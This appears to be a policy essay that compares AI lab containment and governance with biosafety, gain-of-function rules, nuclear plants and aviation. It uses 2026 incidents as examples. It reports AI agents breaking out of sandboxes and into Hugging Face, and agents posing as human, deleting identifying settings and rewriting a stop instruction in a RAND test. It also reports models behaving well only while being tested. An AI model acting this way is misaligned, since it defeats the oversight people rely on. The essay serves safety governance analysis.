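Biologists face a milder version of this problem in gain-of-function research, which alters organisms in ways that can make them more dangerous in order to study them. Federal oversight used to centre on a limited list of pathogens. In July 2026 the White House replaced that approach with one based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), names seven outcomes of concern, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or reconstructing an extinct one. Scientists must keep checking their work against these outcomes. If an experiment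 unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and tell their funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can make them ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

AI developers could likewise classify a model provisionally, test it repeatedly and be required to stop when a result contradicts the classification. Forecasts can improve the initial classification. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that several independent benchmarks had already led Epoch to expect that frontier models with their safeguards off could carry out an attack like the one in July.

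But those benchmarks measured only what the models could do. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, argues that the agents' misalignment was surprising but their skill and persistence shouldn't have been. A developer has to classify a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and viruses have no equivalent of those tendencies. Training also changes many abilities at once, while a biologist usually alters a few properties of one organism. Even after training, tests of a model's biological skill often leave it unclear how dangerous the model is. The first premise therefore holds for AI only in a weaker form. Developers can't look up a model's classification, but they can make a cautious first one and revise it.

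### Barriers against something that plans

A properly maintained laboratory filter that stops particles of a certain size this year will still stop them next year. Viruses evolve, but they don't search for flaws in the filter. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, because the newer model can find flaws that the older one missed. Any certificate for a sandbox therefore has to name the models it covers.

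Agents can defeat a barrier even when nobody has trained them to escape. *Five Things* describes a RAND test of whether software for designing biological molecules could block AI agents while admitting people. The researchers tried warnings, licence terms, prompts that asked for an acknowledgement and checks for signs that a program was using the software. The agents claimed to be human, deleted the settings that identified them as software and rewrote the instruction file telling them to stop. These barriers were weak because the agents could edit them, but a pathogen could not have edited even a weak barrier.

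Laboratory security offers a closer comparison for capable AI agents than containment does, because such an agent resembles a dishonest technician more than a germ. Laboratories have always had to guard against people who plan, which is why the FBI checks everyone who will have access to anthrax bacteria. Many precautions against dishonest technicians, such as temporary keys and tamper-proof logs, also apply to agents. Background checks work poorly for agents, because a model that recognises tests can earn a spotless record by behaving well during them.

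The incidents of 2026 include both kinds of failure, and the examples here are all failures to carry out ordinary practice. Staff explained away alerts, and many runs shared one password. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, say companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal models. *Five Things* adds that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework strongly implied a halt to development after an event like the July break-in. OpenAI did not announce its training pause until four weeks after it disclosed the attack.

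In the autumn, however, OpenAI's red-team agents broke out of virtual machines that the company had specially strengthened, so the usual practice was not enough there, even when done with care. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses OpenAI of wrongly thinking its problem is mostly prosaic. That criticism understates the ordinary lapses of July, but it is a fair warning about more capable models.

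### Containment, release and the factory in between

For most of a model's life, biosafety levels are the wrong part of biology to copy, because a model is valuable when people use it, while a dangerous virus can be worth studying even if it never leaves the lab. A developer that kept every model under the equivalent of BSL-4 would have spent a fortune on models that hardly anyone could use. The stepwise release of modified crops is a closer comparison, since it is based on the assumption that the organism will eventually be released and requires evidence to justify each step.

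That comparison is also imperfect. A company can withdraw a model on its own servers from everyone within a day, whereas a plant breeder can't recall pollen. On the other hand, nobody studies a new maize variety in the hope of turning it into a weapon, while attackers start work on a model as soon as they can reach it and change their methods when one fails. As a result, last month's red-teaming may already be out of date, whereas a field trial is a fair guide to the next season. Published weights present both difficulties, because people try to misuse them and the developer can't recall them.

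Industrial production is a better biological parallel for internal deployment, which fits neither pattern. The American laboratory manual requires stricter precautions for anthrax bacteria grown in quantity than for a first hospital culture, and the Lanzhou vaccine factory caused a large outbreak through an unintended release. By the same reasoning, a developer should strengthen its safeguards as it moves a model from a few experiments to millions of internal tasks, even if the model's abilities have not changed.

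### Who sets the standard

AI companies still write most of the standards they follow. This is mainly a failure to adopt the biologists' practice. Nothing about AI prevents an outside body from writing the rules, although immature tests make some rules hard to write well.

Biology is an imperfect example, though, because the July policy forbids federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research but does not outlaw the research itself. In a footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all of it, including privately funded work, would take a new statute. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight.

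Conditions on grants work well for universities because universities depend on grants. The leading AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. Government contracts provide some leverage, but according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the Pentagon spent about $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, a small sum compared with what frontier developers spend on computing. A law that copied the biologists' funding conditions would therefore not cover the companies that matter most. The rules for anthrax and Ebola are a better template because they bind anyone who holds the organism, regardless of who funds the work.

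Outside evaluators can also have accidents, as the UK AI Security Institute did when models went beyond the scope of its cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded with a plan to bring government institutes, independent evaluators and rival companies together to agree on safer practices for such tests. Evaluators who run dangerous models need containment rules, just as laboratories do.

### Careless rivals

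Under the July policy, an independent body reviews research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, and it aims to finish within 90 days. A virologist who waits that long may not be the first to publish, but rivals at other federally funded laboratories face the same wait. Ninety days can be a large part of an AI company's lead, and its competitors don't have to wait. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for this reason.

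In *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, compares AI development with the virus experiments he blames for the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains disputed. He wants the government to be able to set "speed limits" for AI, but thinks pacing American progress would be futile unless China also paced its own.

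That is a good argument about delays, where the fifth premise is plainly false for AI, but it is much weaker as an argument about containment. An escaped agent or a stolen password harms the company, its neighbours and its customers first, whatever a competitor abroad is doing. The United States restricted its gain-of-function funding without waiting for China to agree. Borelli himself asks for mandatory reports of AI incidents and for extending a presidential order on AI cyber threats to models that companies use only internally, and he makes neither conditional on what China does.

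Containment still puts a careful company at some disadvantage. OpenAI, for example, estimates that monitoring takes 20% more computing. This disadvantage comes from market competition rather than from anything peculiar to AI models, and laboratories would face it too if some of them could skip their biosafety committees.

### Rasmussen's complaint

Some virologists resent the comparison because they think AI companies fare badly in it yet still lecture biologists. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks. A novel virus escapes from Lab 1 and infects a competitor's laboratory. Lab 2 leaks several viruses of its own while boasting about how dangerous they are. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks too. An imagined bystander asks for an investigation, then for stricter regulation,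 and finally wonders whether Congress is still there.

Rasmussen writes that real virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international authorities, and that they "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks."

Her irritation stems from an open letter Amodei published in September, which described five cases in which researchers had used Claude to modify viruses. One concerned making a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) collects the reactions. Rasmussen accused AI companies of promoting fear of "imaginary bioweapons" to keep people from scrutinising their products, and called this an attempt to evade regulation. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, called many of the examples basic research with scary-sounding names. He also objected to a company such as Anthropic being able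 to decide for itself which research was dangerous and shut it down.

Rasmussen is right about the double standard. If a virology institute had let several organisms infect outsiders and taken months to notice some of the infections, few people would accept a promise to do better. The rest of her case is uneven. The charge of evading regulation fits badly with a letter that called for government regulation of the industry, though a company may prefer some rules to others. A company can also be careless with its own agents and still be right that its models could help somebody make a weapon.

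Her account of virology is also more favorable than the record supports. American laboratories are closely inspected, yet they reported 273 releases in 2024. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents, partly because AI is likely to increase the speed and volume of biological work. Basic research can also be dangerous. For example, making bird flu spread better between mammals involves at least two of the seven outcomes on the government's list, transmissibility and host range.

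Andersen's complaint about who decides is harder to answer. The federal review body must consider benefits as well as risks and report publicly on its recommendations each year, but a biologist whom Anthropic cuts off can appeal only to Anthropic.

Rasmussen's satire works only if AI companies ought to meet the standards that laboratories meet. Her complaint is therefore that the companies have failed to carry out biosafety practices, which does not undermine the comparison.

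### Creating a hazard in order to study it

Supporters of gain-of-function research hope to learn which mutations to watch for, so that health authorities can prepare before they arise naturally. Opponents fear that the research will start the kind of epidemic it is meant to prevent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the July policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Infectious disease and biosafety experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

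AI developers face a similar choice when they remove a model's refusals, train it to hack or deliberately build a deceptive one to study deception. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, another LessWrong post, tries to separate this work from ordinary progress. It reserves "gain of function" for abilities that no sane person wants a model to have, such as perhaps knowing whether it is in the real world or a test. The post concedes that this is a spectrum. Most of the abilities that worry people fall in the middle because they have both good and harmful uses. For example, finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user repairs the flaw or exploits it. A ban like the biological one would therefore be hard to write for AI.

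Whether it makes sense to create a hazard in order to study it depends largely on whether the hazard would appear anyway. A comment on the same forum, *Um, what difference are you imagining between this thing and that thing?*, argues that creating new pathogens is a bad idea because they probably won't exist unless somebody creates them. The commenter adds that if giant companies were already making killer viruses and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense to make some first and look for countermeasures.

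A rough calculation shows how much work that assumption does. Suppose the experiment has a probability *e* of releasing the hazard. Without the experiment, the same hazard would appear anyway with probability *p*, and the knowledge gained would then cut its harm by a fraction *r*. The experiment lowers the expected harm if

*p* × *r* > *e*.

If *e* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, *p* has to exceed 1%. A virus with a 0.1% chance of arising in nature fails the test by a factor of ten. A hacking ability that several rivals will almost certainly have within a year would pass even if the chance of escape were nearly 10%.

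That last figure is worrying for the argument, because each company that builds a dangerous model on the grounds that others will do so makes *p* larger for the rest, and all of them can then justify themselves. It is also easy to exaggerate *r*, which should include only what researchers could not have learned from a safer experiment. This is why *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends considering safer alternatives before research on AI-enabled biology begins. For example, researchers can often study deception in a model too weak to do damage, much as biologists use a strain that can't survive outside the laboratory. And if the company keeps the results to itself, they do little to help anyone else defend against the hazard.

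By this standard, measuring an ability a model already has is usually easy to defend. *Five Things* reports that in a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Claude Opus 5 designed pieces of DNA that would get past at least one screening method for 7 of 10 target pathogens. Anthropic was releasing the model anyway, so the test mostly revealed a hazard rather than adding one.

The persistent research model that caused most of July's damage is closer to gain of function. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes it as an internal-only prototype. Studying such a model may still have been worthwhile, since rivals will probably build persistent agents too. But OpenAI got *e* badly wrong by running the model behind a package server that earlier agents had already used to reach the internet.

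The review process for biology would transfer to AI better than the ban. Before an agency funds research that might be dangerous, scientists must submit a full analysis of risks and benefits, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no such concern. AI developers could accept random audits of the same kind. The biological policy won't require this of them. It exempts purely computational work from the ban, even the use of models to design new organisms, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

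### Nuclear plants and aviation

Nuclear plants rely on physical separation much more than AI companies do. Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear systems, told Booth that the two industries have very different ideas of what is safe. Physical separation suits the training and storage of a frontier model, which happen in a few large data centres where inspectors could work permanently and engineers could cut outside connections. OpenAI's decision to train offline was a step in this direction.

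The comparison with a nuclear reactor suits a finished model badly. A reactor can operate entirely inside a secured site because only its electricity has to leave. A model's product is its answers and actions, so the code it writes has to leave the secured site and run elsewhere. Reactor designs also stay in service for decades, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

Aviation is the better guide once a model is in wide use. Airlines fly many near-identical copies of one design, so a design flaw is present in all of them, as it is in the copies of a model that serve millions of people. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. Certification transfers poorly to AI, because engineers test an aircraft for specified conditions over several years, while people ask a model to do almost anything. Accident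 investigation transfers well, because agents leave detailed records of their actions, and often of their reasoning, which give an investigator at least as much to work with as a flight recorder does.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) bases its proposal partly on American aviation, where one agency investigates accidents and another turns the lessons into rules. Developers would write a safety case about national security before releasing a frontier model. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then examine the model, find the cause and require every relevant developer to fix it.

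This definition doesn't depend on how much harm resulted, unlike most of the triggers in current state laws. Ortega wrote it for publicly released models, but it would also work for internal ones. A claim that sandboxed agents could not reach the internet was false by May 26, when OpenAI staff noticed them online. A report would have been due the next day, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

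So far investigations depend on the companies' cooperation. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report drew on internal models and private information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI chose to share. After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on the attack on August 26, but OpenAI did not disclose everything (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which METR's report did quote. In an air crash investigation,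 the airline would not decide how much of the evidence to release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would at least make large developers report significant incidents and preserve technical records for investigators.

Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes. Even the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, left the rest of the world able to study it. The same approach suits AI agents that delete files or break into websites, but not a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the first accident could kill millions. For such a model, the stricter practices of nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories remain the better guide.
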